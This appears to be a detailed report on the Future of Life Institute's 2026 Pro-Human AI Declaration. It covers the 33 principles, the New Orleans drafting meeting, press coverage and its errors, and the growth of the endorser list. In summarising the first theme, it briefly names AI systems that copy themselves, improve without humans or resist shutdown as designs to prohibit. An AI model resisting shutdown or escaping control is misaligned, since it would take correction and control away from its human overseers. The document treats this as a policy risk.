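# The Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026: responses, endorsements and influence

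## What the Declaration says and how it was made

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is a list of 33 principles for governing artificial intelligence, with a short preamble. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies, released it on 4 March 2026 with a coalition of American conservatives, progressives, labour unions and religious groups. FLI convened the meetings where the coalition agreed on the text, and it runs a website where organisations and individuals can endorse the Declaration. The Declaration has no legal force, so it can only have an effect through people who campaign on it or write parts of it into law.

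### The preamble and the five themes

FLI wrote the preamble, which contrasts two ways of developing AI. In the first, which FLI calls a "race to replace", companies build AI that replaces people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, and power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. In the second, people keep AI as a tool they can control, and its owners answer for what it does.

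The Declaration groups its 33 principles under five themes. Each principle has a title and a sentence or two of text, and some would require much more action than others.

The first theme, "Keeping Humans in Charge", contains the demands about the most advanced systems. One principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Another would require an off-switch that lets human operators promptly shut down any powerful AI system. Developers would also have to avoid designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. For highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control, the coalition wants an independent body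 to review each project before development starts, with the power to forbid it.

"Avoiding Concentration of Power" is the vaguest of the five. Its principles oppose AI monopolies and rule out bailouts and regulatory exemptions for AI companies, but the one on sharing AI's economic benefits "broadly" gives no mechanism, such as a tax or public ownership. The principle on major transitions is more specific. Changes that AI brings to work and civic life would need democratic support, and neither companies nor governments could impose them by decree.

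Most of the Declaration's material on children and chatbots is under "Protecting the Human Experience". Under these principles, companies could not exploit children through emotional attachment to an AI, and they would have to test chatbots before release, much as drug makers test medicines, for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts. The "Bot-or-Not Labeling" principle would require clear labels on AI-generated content that a person could reasonably mistake for human work. Another would require AI systems to identify themselves as artificial and forbid them from posing as professionals.

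Under "Human Agency and Liberty", the Declaration says that lawmakers must not grant AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a company, for instance, own property and sue. It also says that developers should not build systems that would deserve legal personhood. It does not explain how to tell whether a system would deserve it. The same theme gives people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in AI training datasets and conclusions that an AI has drawn about them.

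The last theme, "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies", is mostly about liability. Developers and deployers would be legally liable for defects and for misrepresenting what their systems can do, with time limits on lawsuits that allow for harm that emerges slowly. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for a prohibited system aimed at children or for one that caused catastrophic harm. An AI doing the work of a doctor, lawyer, financial adviser or therapist would have the duties of that profession, including obtaining informed consent and disclosing conflicts of interest.

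It is uncertain how firmly endorsers support each principle. One version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), laid out as a printed document, includes a line above the principles stating that signatories agree "with the spirit" of them. The website has no such line between the preamble and the first theme. Project Liberty Institute, an endorsing organisation, backed the "animating vision" but said that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

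Accounts differ on the number of principles. An Agence France-Presse report that the newspaper Dawn carried on 5 March gave 34, probably because of an earlier version on the drafting meeting's event page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In that version, the rule that companies must describe their systems' capabilities honestly appears under both the first and fifth themes.

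### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

FLI had organised public appeals about AI before. In March 2023 it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who later joined the AI race with his own laboratory, xAI, as the report in Dawn recalled.

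Although the pause got the most press attention, the letter also listed longer-term requests to policymakers, including liability for harm caused by AI, independent auditing, and watermarking to help people tell real content from synthetic. All three have close counterparts among the 33 principles of 2026.

The second appeal was the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence that FLI released on 22 October 2025. The Declaration's principle on superintelligence nearly repeats it. Both call for a prohibition and set the same two conditions for lifting it, "broad scientific consensus" on safe and controllable development and "strong public buy-in". But the Declaration requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely, while the Statement required consensus that it "will be done" safely. On a strict reading, the Declaration's condition is easier to meet, because scientists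 might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that competing companies would use it.

Many of the same people supported both the 2025 statement and the Declaration. The statement's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Richard Branson and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom later endorsed the Declaration. (The Future of Life Institute (FLI) website now dates the announcement 27 March 2026, after the Declaration, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that it dates from October 2025.) An FLI newsletter soon reported almost 65,000 signatures on the statement, and FLI's website later listed 134,015.

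So an alliance of left and right against superintelligence existed more than four months before the Declaration. In 2026, FLI added a wider range of subjects. A teachers' union or a parents' group with little to say about superintelligence could find its own concerns in the other 32 principles.

### The New Orleans meeting

According to the launch press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the Declaration over several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for the technology news site The Verge, is the fullest account by an outsider. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, sent out the invitations. After a trial meeting in Manhattan, about 90 political, religious and community leaders came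 to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, not knowing who else would be there until they walked into the room. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but FLI's document and event page both give the dates as 26–28 January.

The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the attendance list private, but its event page names about 100 people, including a dozen FLI staff and several facilitators. The page also names staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the progressive Roosevelt Institute and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, but none of these four organisations endorsed the Declaration.

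Richardson described the sessions in *Keep the Future Human*, written for the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious network whose association endorsed the Declaration. Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, opened by warning of a "race to replace" and asked the group to produce a declaration by the end of the meeting. The group then discussed set questions about whether AI would concentrate wealth and power or distribute them, whether it would improve or erode human dignity, and what it would do to personal agency, freedom and privacy. These questions closely match the Declaration's second, third and fourth themes, and the preamble uses Aguirre's phrase, so FLI evidently supplied the framing. It is harder to judge how much the participants contributed to individual principles, because neither Richardson nor Nguyen records who proposed what.

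Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. Joe Allen, of the advocacy group Humans First, was surprised at how quickly people from opposed camps agreed. One of the points of agreement he listed was that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons. The final text omits that point, and the only weapons it mentions are weapons of mass destruction.

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen corporate interests dominate other events on AI and society through their size and funding. FLI had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, which produced 23 principles for AI research. Supporters of those principles included Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Aguirre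 said that the Declaration was not an attempt to redo Asilomar. He argued that his former colleagues now ran large corporations and were trying to build artificial general intelligence before their rivals and to satisfy shareholders before addressing safety.

The exclusion seems to have applied to the big developers rather than to every AI company, since the event page lists the chief executives of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and of a firm called Servitium AI. It still affects how much the 94% figure shows, because the figure measures agreement among people FLI had picked, without the companies that would have to carry out most of the principles.

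### Release and first supporters

In the five weeks between the meeting and the launch, FLI also tested the principles on voters in a survey (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). The press release of 4 March listed supporters from every part of the coalition. Those on the right were the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank; Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Beck, the founder of Blaze Media. Those on the left were Progressive Democrats of America; the consumer group Public Citizen; the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader; and Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

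Three labour bodies endorsed the Declaration at the start. They were the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO union federation. Religious supporters included the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual. Hardin put the number of other individual endorsers at more than 100, and it has grown since.

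Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not go to New Orleans but took part in the drafting after months of conversations with Tegmark. She explained the Declaration's purpose to Nguyen. Her union by itself could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, she said, but they would start to worry if other unions, religious organisations and some allies from the opposing party made the same demand. Allen was more cautious about what a document could do, saying that people can inspire a pro-human movement but cannot engineer one.

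### Four tests of influence

Weingarten's theory is hard to check. Several of the Declaration's demands predate it, and many of its endorsers were working on AI before they signed, so a later bill or campaign can look like a result of the Declaration even if it wasn't. Four kinds of evidence help show whether the Declaration had an influence.

The most direct evidence of influence is a legislator or campaigner citing the Declaration as a source. Credit from FLI is weaker evidence, because FLI has an interest in the document's success. Shared wording is useful evidence when it is distinctive. The phrase "bot-or-not" in a bill would suggest influence, but "human control" is too generic to do so, and a clause on scientific consensus and public buy-in could just as well come from the 2025 statement. If endorsers or participants also worked on a later project, the Declaration could have affected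 it through them, though they might have done the same work anyway.

The simplest test is timing, because a policy can come from the Declaration only if it was written later. Suppose a state senator files a bill in October 2025 that requires labels on AI-generated images and denies AI systems legal personhood. She endorses the Declaration in March 2026, and her legislature passes the bill in May. The Declaration cannot be the source of the bill's contents, because she wrote the bill months before the Declaration's release. At most, the Declaration helped the bill through the final vote. A newspaper might well call the bill the Declaration's first victory anyway, because it resembles two of the 33 principles and its sponsor is an endorser. If she had amended the bill in April to add criminal penalties for executives, that clause would pass the test, and it would be worth asking her where she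 got it.

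## How the press reported it

The first reports of the Declaration focused mostly on who had signed it. NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) described an "unlikely band" of leaders who had set aside their political differences. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) took a similar approach, and Dawn ran it in Pakistan the next day. Nguyen, writing for The Verge, described the closed meeting in New Orleans and presented it as the start of a political resistance to AI. *Pro-Human Declaration outlines roadmap for responsible AI development* (2026), from the Indian business and technology site The Mainstream, focused more on the lack of American rules on AI.

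| Report | Main angle | People quoted | Superintelligence ban | Pentagon–Anthropic dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Unlikely allies | Joe Allen, Brendan Steinhauser | Absent | Absent |
| Nguyen, The Verge | Secret meeting | Randi Weingarten, Joe Allen, Emilia Javorsky, Anthony Aguirre, Alan Minsky | Absent | Near the end |
| AFP | Unlikely allies | Max Tegmark | Absent | Absent |
| The Mainstream | Missing US rules | Max Tegmark, Dean Ball | Included | Prominent |

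### The unlikely allies

Reporters led with the signatories. Nguyen wrote that she had never seen a wider range of them on a political document, and NBC News counted more than 40 organisations behind the declaration. To explain the lack of partisan conflict, Allen told Nguyen that if people learn there is poison in the water supply, most of them will be against it whatever their party. He admitted that AI was a little trickier because Americans had begun to associate AI models with political parties, seeing Musk's Grok as the right's AI and Anthropic's as the "woke" one.

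The alliance was less new than these reports made it look. Tegmark told AFP that a coalition this broad had never before endorsed such a clear alternative. That may be true of the full list of principles, but none of the four reports mentions FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which many of the same people had signed. For background, AFP mentioned the 2023 letter and Nguyen mentioned the 2017 Asilomar conference, so their readers could easily have concluded that left and right first came together on AI in New Orleans.

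### How much of the text readers learned

The ban on superintelligence is probably the most drastic measure in the Declaration, yet NBC News, The Verge and AFP all left it out. They may have been following Hardin, whose press release does not mention it either. Hardin gave three examples of the Declaration's principles: no legal personhood for AI, "bot-or-not" labels, and criminal liability for executives. AFP gave the same three in the same order. Tegmark raised superintelligence with AFP, complaining that a few powerful companies openly want to build something that could replace every human job, but AFP did not mention that the Declaration would forbid them to build it.

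The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had some reason to put its other demands ahead of the ban. It had already made news with the ban in October, and labels and liability were newer topics. The ban was also one of the less popular principles. In FLI's survey before the launch, 69% of voters supported it, a large majority but tied for the lowest result on its summary page.

A legislator could have picked up the idea of criminal penalties for AI executives from AFP's report, but the report did not mention that the coalition wanted to prohibit superintelligence. A later bill to prohibit it is therefore more likely to have come from the October statement or from someone who had read the Declaration itself.

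NBC News quoted the preamble at length but explained little of what follows it. It listed three titles from the theme on concentration of power, such as "Shared Prosperity", without the accompanying sentences. It also called the document a "declaration of human rights for the AI age", although most of the principles are rules for AI systems and the companies that make them.

Nguyen wrote of "five guidelines" and did not mention that the five themes contain 33 principles. Several of her examples came from Allen's memory of what people had agreed on in New Orleans. One of these, about lethal autonomous weapons, is not in the final text.

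The Mainstream gave the fullest account of the Declaration. Besides the superintelligence ban, it covered off-switches, the prohibition on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, and the testing of chatbots before release. Some of its paraphrases are loose. It made "democratic approval" a condition for lifting the ban, whereas the Declaration asks for strong public buy-in, which a favourable opinion poll might satisfy. It also presented the tests as mainly for products aimed at younger users, but the testing principle covers chatbots for people of any age.

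### Who got to speak

These reporters quoted only supporters on the Declaration itself. Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which endorsed the Declaration, as did Allen's group, Humans First. Two of Nguyen's five interviewees, Aguirre and Javorsky, work for FLI, and the other three endorsed the Declaration. The one outsider was Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, whom The Mainstream quoted only on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. None of the outlets reported asking an AI company for comment, although the Declaration would expose some AI company executives to criminal penalties.

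As a result, nobody challenged the supporters' claims about the Declaration's prospects. Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he could not foresee any political opposition to it from the left or the right. AFP ended its report by noting that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House had fiercely criticised FLI's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China get ahead. This was the only criticism in the four reports. AFP did not name the critics, and their complaint was about FLI in general, but it suggests that Minsky was too optimistic.

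Allen told NBC News that the signers ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites". He also called the Declaration the product of "painstaking consensus", which seems to conflict with the surprise he expressed in Nguyen's report at how quickly people agreed. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the drafting workshops came before the New Orleans meeting.

NBC News disclosed that its reporter was on a fellowship funded through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that has received money from FLI. According to the editor's note, neither Tarbell nor FLI had any input into the reporting. The article is no more favourable to the Declaration than the other three, so there is little reason to think the money affected it.

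### Mistakes and where they came from

Besides AFP's count of 34 principles and Nguyen's date of early January for the meeting, the launch reports contain several errors when checked against FLI's own documents. Some of these errors came from FLI. Nguyen at first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory because FLI's information included it, and The Verge later corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate organisation. This was the most serious error because the AFL-CIO is the largest union federation in the United States, and its signature would have put much of American organised labour behind the Declaration.

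FLI also misdated its own advertising campaign, which it had announced on 9 February. Hardin wrote on 4 March that the campaign had begun "earlier this month", perhaps in a sentence drafted in February, and AFP and Dawn repeated the claim. Hardin gave the budget as "up to $8 million", but AFP reported it as $8 million.

Reporters made other mistakes that did not come from FLI. NBC News called Rice the Biden administration's national security adviser, but she held that post under Obama. Nguyen described Nader as a Democratic presidential candidate, though his best-known campaign, in 2000, was for the Green Party. She also named a "Screen Writers Guild" among the signatories, but FLI's list of endorsers includes no writers' union. She probably meant the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA.

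Nguyen also slightly misread the survey, reporting that the most popular principle won 80% support. According to the Future of Life Institute, 80% of voters preferred a general vision of AI under human control to one of fast, lightly regulated development. The most popular principle had 85% support.

The Mainstream quoted Tegmark as saying that polls now show 95% of Americans opposed to "an unregulated race to superintelligence". It did not examine the figure or say which polls he meant. FLI's February survey does not support a figure that high on the nearest comparable question, where 10% of voters chose fast, lightly regulated development. Even if every undecided voter counted as an opponent, the total would be 90%.

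Other websites repeated some of the errors. *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, a retelling of Nguyen's report on the video-game site Attack of the Fanboy, repeats the incorrect early January date. Its headline adds that the coalition "shocked even the organizers", but the person who expressed surprise to Nguyen was Allen, a guest. The site also repeated the mistake about Rice in a retelling of the NBC News report. The Institute for Family Studies, an endorser, posted the opening of Nguyen's report, including the wrong date, on its website.

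### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While Nguyen was working on her report, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over whether the military could use its AI for lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. On 27 February, according to The Mainstream, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it had refused to give the Pentagon unlimited access to its technology. The government normally uses that label for companies linked to China. Within hours, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. FLI released the Declaration five days later.

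The Mainstream treated the dispute as its main evidence that the United States needs rules for AI. It quoted Ball's view that this was more than a contract disagreement, and that the country was having its first conversation "about control over AI systems". Nguyen put the dispute near the end of her report, in a list of alarming events from the days before publication. The list also included the American attack on Iran, in which she wrote that the military used tools powered by Anthropic, and reports of coming layoffs. She wrote as if the dispute was over, but Anthropic soon sued the Trump administration.

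*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates from a month before Hegseth's decision, and The Mainstream correctly reported that the text came first. The dispute could therefore affect how reporters presented the Declaration, but not its content. It did not affect all of the coverage, since NBC News and AFP ignored the dispute. The Declaration may also have received less attention that week because the United States had just gone to war with Iran.

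Nguyen reported in The Verge that the people in New Orleans agreed about lethal autonomous weapons, and later described a fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the same kind of weapon. The declaration's principles that apply to this dispute are much more general. One is that humans should have the authority and capacity to override AI systems. Another is that major transitions should have democratic support, by which standard neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon should have settled the matter alone. A reader of the coverage might nevertheless think that the coalition had taken a position on the dispute itself.

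The dispute is in some ways an awkward example for FLI. Aguirre told Nguyen that the US government was the one institution that could have meaningfully controlled the AI companies, and that it now wanted to keep them unrestrained. But Anthropic wanted a restriction, and the government punished it for insisting. Aguirre also said that the only real threat to an AI company now comes from other AI companies, which fits better with OpenAI's quick agreement to sign with the Pentagon after Anthropic held out.

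### Coverage abroad and after the launch

The reports from outside the United States were second-hand. Dawn printed AFP's Washington story almost word for word. The Mainstream credited Ball's remarks to "a newspaper" and did not say where Tegmark had made his, so it probably interviewed neither man. A few searches in French, German and Spanish turned up no reports of the launch. This is weak evidence that there were none, because nearly all the results were in English, and AFP, which also publishes in those languages, may have translated its story. The coalition includes churches and unions, but quick searches turned up nothing in the religious or union press either, though they could easily have missed small publications.

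The Declaration appeared in the news again on 19 April, when a Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) article about AI safety advocates and influencers called it "a shared declaration of AI policy priorities" and quoted two of its themes, one in shortened form. Advocates who worry about human extinction had placed people in AI laboratories, universities and the federal government, but had difficulty persuading the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers that has endorsed the Declaration, had found that people worry more about AI causing job losses and harming relationships than about it causing extinction. Populist anger at AI companies gave the advocates a new opportunity, and the Declaration was an example of it.

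Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue that had Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper introduced the four men as endorsers of the Declaration. Sanders does not appear in FLI's press release or among the prominent names at the top of its list of endorsers. The confusion may come from the Progressive Democrats of America, which endorsed the Declaration and had drafted him to run for president in 2016.

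Mentions like this one make the Declaration's influence harder to trace, because a reader who took an idea from "a shared declaration" would not know which document to credit.

It is unclear how often the press mentioned the Declaration after April. A petition page run by the campaign group Ekō, titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, offers slight evidence that prominent coverage was scarce. For further reading, it links to the Declaration and two news articles, one from May about Pope Leo's first encyclical and one from July about New York nurses replaced by AI. Neither headline mentions the Declaration. To attract signatures, Ekō would presumably have linked to a prominent report about the Declaration if it had one, but it may simply have preferred articles about AI's effects on people. FLI gave reporters a new occasion to write about the coalition in September, when it held the Pro-Human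 Assembly in Washington.

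## Who signed, and how the list grew

More than 40 organisations supported the Declaration at its launch. Nine months later its website put the total at 313 organisations and 908 people. Most of that growth came in the first few weeks, and most of the organisations that joined after the launch are much smaller than the original supporters.

### How endorsing works

Organisations and "prominent individuals" can endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* through a form on its website, which was still open on 5 December 2026. The form asks for an institutional email address, which gives the Future of Life Institute (FLI) some assurance that a person who claims to represent a university or a union has an account there. Members of the public can sign Ekō's separate petition instead.

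The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the Declaration among its open letters and describes the same checks for all of them. FLI says every signature it publishes goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a staff member. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public statement in which they say they signed.

The names on the site suggest that FLI applied these rules loosely. The individual endorsers include a 12-year-old boy, a seventh-grader, a school bus driver and dozens of students, few of whom are prominent in the usual sense. One engineer gave only initials and entered "Censored" as an employer. The duplicate filter also missed more than 40 individual entries that repeat an earlier one, and one Brazilian professor appears four times.

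This means the totals are less precise than they look, but it casts little doubt on the famous signatories, several of whom have talked to reporters about the Declaration.

### Fast growth, then almost none

The table combines numbers from the launch with numbers from later copies of the website. NBC News reported the first figure for organisations, and Hardin the first for individuals. The April and May figures are counts of the printed names, including repeats. By July the site had a counter, which showed four names followed by "and 904 more".

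| Date in 2026 | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | More than 40 | More than 100 |
| 19 April | 310 | No count |
| 12 May | 310 | About 900 |
| 17 July | 313 | 908 |
| 5 December | 313 | 908 |

Most of the individuals probably signed in March. After the prominent names at the top, the list seems to run in the order in which people signed. *Signatory to the Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a public record of staff activity at the University of New England in Australia, dates one signature to March 2026. The only endorser from that university is Wellett Potter, a senior lecturer in law, who appears at about the 540th place and again near the end. If the record refers to the first entry, at least 540 people had signed by the end of March. If it refers to the second, nearly everyone on the list had signed by then.

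The number of signatory organisations followed a similar course, rising from a little over 40 to 310 in less than seven weeks. The Future of Life Institute then added none between 19 April and 12 May. Three more appeared by mid-July.

After that, neither number changed for more than four and a half months, and the total stayed at exactly 908. It looks as if nobody updated the counter. People may have stopped signing because the Declaration was no longer news and the most interested groups had already joined, but an open form would normally bring in at least a few names over such a long period. Two events in September should also have encouraged people to sign. FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief*, for Fortune,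 that the resignation began days of upheaval in the industry. The three weeks without a new organisation in the spring suggest that FLI had already been adding names in batches.

The December figures are therefore best read as a rough count of who had signed by early summer, and they are probably a little too high for that date. If the counter includes the same repeated entries as the spring list, about 860 people and just under 300 organisations had signed.

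FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence has about 150 times as many signatures as the Declaration has individual endorsers. This is not a fair comparison, because FLI invited the general public to sign the 2025 statement but directed them to a petition for the Declaration. The Declaration's list therefore does not measure popular support, and its value to FLI depends on who is on it.

### What kinds of organisation joined

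The spring list names 310 organisations, but 14 are repeats, which leaves 296. The numbers below are approximate, because many organisations are obscure and some would fit in two groups. The rest are research institutes, civic groups, magazines, schools and many bodies that are hard to classify.

| Type | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, mostly small | 130 | Travel Lemming, Happy Path Apps |
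| AI safety groups | 30 | ControlAI, Pause AI, Encode |
| Child safety and mental health groups | 10 | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative |
| Faith groups, including schools and media | 10 | Congress of Christian Leaders, Pauline Media Studies |
| Labour bodies | 3 | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |

All three labour bodies signed on the first day, and no other union had joined by May. This is a problem for Randi Weingarten's theory that lawmakers would give way to pressure from many unions and religious organisations at once. The later signatory most like a union is the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, a trade association whose members have an obvious interest in synthetic voices.

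A few more religious organisations signed later, including a Buddhist initiative on AI, a Catholic media centre, a community of nuns and a Christian school. No church or denomination signed as a body, but individual clergy did, among them seven rabbis.

Most of the politically experienced organisations are near the top of the list, which suggests they joined at or soon after the launch. They include Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Economic Security Project. Some substantial groups signed later, such as Protect Democracy, the suicide-prevention group SAVE, Smartphone Free Childhood US and the Arizona Green Party, the only branch of a political party on the list. Few of the later signatories have nearly as many members as a teachers' union.

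At least 14 of the businesses are named after the person who signed for them, including a photographer, a travel agent and a musician. Many others are probably one-person firms too, but this isn't clear from their names. Two different people gave their organisation as "Humanity", and another of the 310 entries is "Self".

At least 40 of the organisations are outside the United States, judging by their names and the details their signers gave. They include a law firm in Beijing, an Alzheimer's foundation in Catalonia and AI safety groups in France, Spain, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates. FLI had described the launch coalition almost entirely in terms of American politics, so the New Orleans meeting contributed little to this part of the list. These organisations are also unlikely to put much pressure on Congress.

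### Who signed for them

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists organisations and individuals separately but in nearly the same order, so readers can often match an organisation with the person who entered it. For a small firm that person is usually the founder, but for a large institution it can be someone with no evident authority to speak for it.

The clearest example is the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, in Brazil, which appears twice among the organisations under its initials, UFRGS. The people in the matching places on the individual list are an undergraduate and another student. Fourteen people from the university signed, including several full professors, so the Declaration evidently had real support there, but the university itself may not have endorsed it. A Norwegian secondary school and a college in Quebec are each matched to one of their teachers. Checking for an institutional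 email address would not have caught these cases, since students and teachers have one too.

The opposite also happened. Several leaders signed the Declaration while their organisations stayed off the list:

- Walter Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, which would have brought in a large part of American Protestantism.
- Ryan Anderson heads the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, and one of its fellows signed as well.
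- Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging app.
- Three senior people from the philanthropic group Omidyar Network signed, including its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky.

Four staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, did the same. An organisation with a board or a large membership may need months to approve a text with 33 principles, and some organisations may have read the principles and decided not to endorse them. But a reader who sees "President, National Association of Evangelicals" beside a name could easily assume that the association endorsed the declaration.

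Academia is the best-represented field among the individual signatories, who include the economists Daron Acemoğlu and David Autor, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and a great many computer scientists. Actors from SAG-AFTRA are another large group, and 21 people list FLI as their organisation. The few politicians include Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California, a city councillor from Burbank and a candidate for the Florida House of Representatives. Going by the titles on the spring list, no sitting member of Congress or of a state legislature had endorsed the Declaration. Any link between the Declaration and a bill is therefore more likely to run through advocates or staff than through the sponsor's signature.

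### Endorsements with conditions

Two organisations attached statements to their endorsements. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which works on technology for the labour movement, supports the "spirit" of the principles and adds eight labour demands. The spring list shows no statement under the Institute's name, so the Institute may have added its statement later, though the site could also have kept it behind a link.

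A labour body would understandably want more, since no principle mentions unions, collective bargaining, wages or layoffs. The Declaration requires "democratic support" for major changes to work, but that could mean a vote in a legislature, which would give workers at a particular company no say in how their employer uses AI. The coalition included people who disagree about unions, and leaving the subject out probably made agreement easier. The Institute then had to put its demands in a separate document that none of the other endorsers has signed.

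Project Liberty Institute's reservations about liability and competition are more about missing detail, which the declaration does lack. The principle on developer liability does not say how developers and deployers would divide the cost when both contributed to a harm, or whether an injured person would have to prove negligence. The principle on monopolies says they "must be avoided" but not whether regulators should break up companies, block mergers or force them to share technology. Lawmakers would have to settle these questions, and the endorsers might well disagree about the answers. Tomicah Tillemann, the Institute's president, also signed as an individual, without conditions.

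Other endorsers may also have had doubts, because anyone who agreed "with the spirit" of the text could sign without mentioning the principles they disliked. The two organisations that explained their doubts may just have been more careful than the rest.

### Mustafa Suleyman

The most surprising endorser is Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's development of AI models as chief executive of Microsoft AI. FLI had kept the big developers, including Microsoft, out of the drafting.

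Suleyman is not among the roughly 900 people on the spring list, so he must have signed later. If the counter was accurate in July and has been right since, he signed by 17 July. If FLI stopped updating it, he could have signed at any time up to December. He does not appear to have said publicly that he signed, or why. The only evidence for his endorsement is FLI's website, so it deserves some caution until he or Microsoft confirms it. Microsoft was not among the organisations on the spring list.

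His earlier positions make his signature harder to explain. He did not sign FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* pointed out at the time. According to Gizmodo, FLI included comments from him and other industry leaders in the statement's materials, though none of them had signed. Two months later, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he said he intended to build superintelligence himself, but promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us".

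The Declaration contains almost the same ban as the statement Suleyman had declined to sign. Under that ban, scientists and the public would decide when development could go ahead, whereas Suleyman's promise leaves the decision to Microsoft. He may think the two positions are compatible, if he expects scientists to agree that Microsoft's approach is safe. He may also have signed because of the other 32 principles, accepting the ban's general aim but not its exact terms.

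Microsoft AI's website describes Suleyman's goal as "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays controllable and in the service of humanity, and that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it". The Declaration's preamble calls for "controllable AI tools" that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". Both use phrases that are common in debates about AI, and Suleyman was already promising controllable superintelligence in December 2025, before the New Orleans meeting. The close resemblance is therefore better evidence of why he might have signed than of influence in either direction.

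On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct for developing AI models, with a chain of command and a list of constraints. Herrera described the code as centred on control of the models and the primacy of humans. Suleyman told Herrera that the industry did not sufficiently agree that technology should serve humanity, and that "we don't want to create something that we can't control". He called on the leading laboratories to coordinate, which he said meant telling responsible third parties how capable their models are.

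That proposal overlaps with the Declaration's principle that companies must represent their systems' capabilities honestly. It falls well short of the principle on independent oversight, because outsiders would learn about a model but could not forbid it. Suleyman told Herrera that the laboratories had discussed outside evaluators for years but still had to agree on who would be neutral, what they would do and when they would start. He also declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at.

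Herrera's report does not mention the Declaration, although an interview about putting humans first was an obvious place for Suleyman to bring it up. He may have signed the Declaration before the code came out, so it could have had some influence on the code. But he did not credit it, and he already held the ideas behind the code before FLI's coalition met.

### Other AI company staff, and a missing name

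No other chief executive of a leading AI company appears on the spring list, but a few employees do: a research engineer at Google DeepMind, a research scientist at Google and two software engineers at Meta. Ramana Kumar, a former DeepMind research scientist, also signed. Nobody on the list gave OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI as an employer.

This small number is weak evidence of what people inside the companies think. An engineer at one of them who agreed with all 33 principles might still prefer not to sign, because endorsers have to put their names and usually their employers on a public website, and the Declaration calls for criminal penalties for some AI executives. Those who did sign spoke only for themselves, and their employers have not endorsed the Declaration.

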